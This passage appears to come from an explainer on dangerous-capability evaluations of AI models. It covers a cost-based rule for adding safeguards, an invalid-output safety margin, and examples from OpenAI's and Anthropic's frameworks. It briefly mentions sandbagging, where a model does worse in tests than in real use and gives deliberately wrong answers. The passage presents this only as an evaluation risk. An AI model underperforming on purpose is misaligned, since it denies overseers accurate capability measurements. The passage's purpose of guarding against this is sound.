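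A developer can weigh the two errors with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the model is truly above the threshold, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a false alarm. Safeguards are worth adding if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the true success rate is above 60% exceeds 10%. Assuming that every success rate was equally plausible before the test, that probability is about 1% given the unconstrained result and about 60% given the constrained one. The developer should therefore act on the constrained score but not on the unconstrained one, even though the constrained score is far from statistically distinguishable from the 60% trigger. Nobody knows precisely how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, but the rule shows why a developer who considers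 a miss much worse shouldn't wait for the whole confidence interval to rise above 60%.

### A provisional safety margin

If nobody has run the constrained test, the developer can add the invalid-output rate to the unconstrained score and compare the total with the trigger. In the example, the total is 67%, so the developer can't rule out that format repair would take the model past 60%. With 15 or fewer invalid outputs instead of 30, the total would have stayed below 60%, so a format mask could not have changed the verdict on these tasks.

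The developer can then run the constrained test or treat the model as having reached the trigger until someone does. OpenAI followed a similar sequence with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. It then gathered more evidence and reached a firm conclusion on 1 September. OpenAI's framework also addresses sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions. If elicitation can't overcome the problem, the framework recommends a "conservative upper bound" on the results from tests without sandbagging.

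The invalid-output margin is much easier to calculate than some earlier buffers, because the invalid-output rate, or the share of spoiled runs for an agent, comes directly from the logs. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer to leave room for models to improve with scale before they reached a threshold. Anthropic later dropped the figure because its techniques could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed.

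The margin usually overstates the effect of a mask, so the developer could use the 61% accuracy on valid outputs as a central estimate and 67% as an upper limit. That limit applies only to these 200 tasks, and allowing for sampling error over similar tasks raises it to about 73%.

The margin also covers only the errors that the chosen constraint would prevent. Well-formed refusals and deliberately wrong answers in valid JSON don't count toward the invalid-output rate. If asking for JSON has damaged the model's reasoning, letting it answer in free text could raise the score by more than 15 points. A margin calculated from JSON errors also leaves out any gain from a legality mask, which would have to be estimated from a separate count of illegal actions.

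Larger gaps can come from the resources the model receives. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not meet the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but suggests that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, may have underestimated the model. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants could spend two to three hours, which the review values at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers recommend giving the model more tokens or publishing how its score changes with the number it can use. Even if all its outputs had been valid, making the format margin zero, more tokens might still have raised the score.
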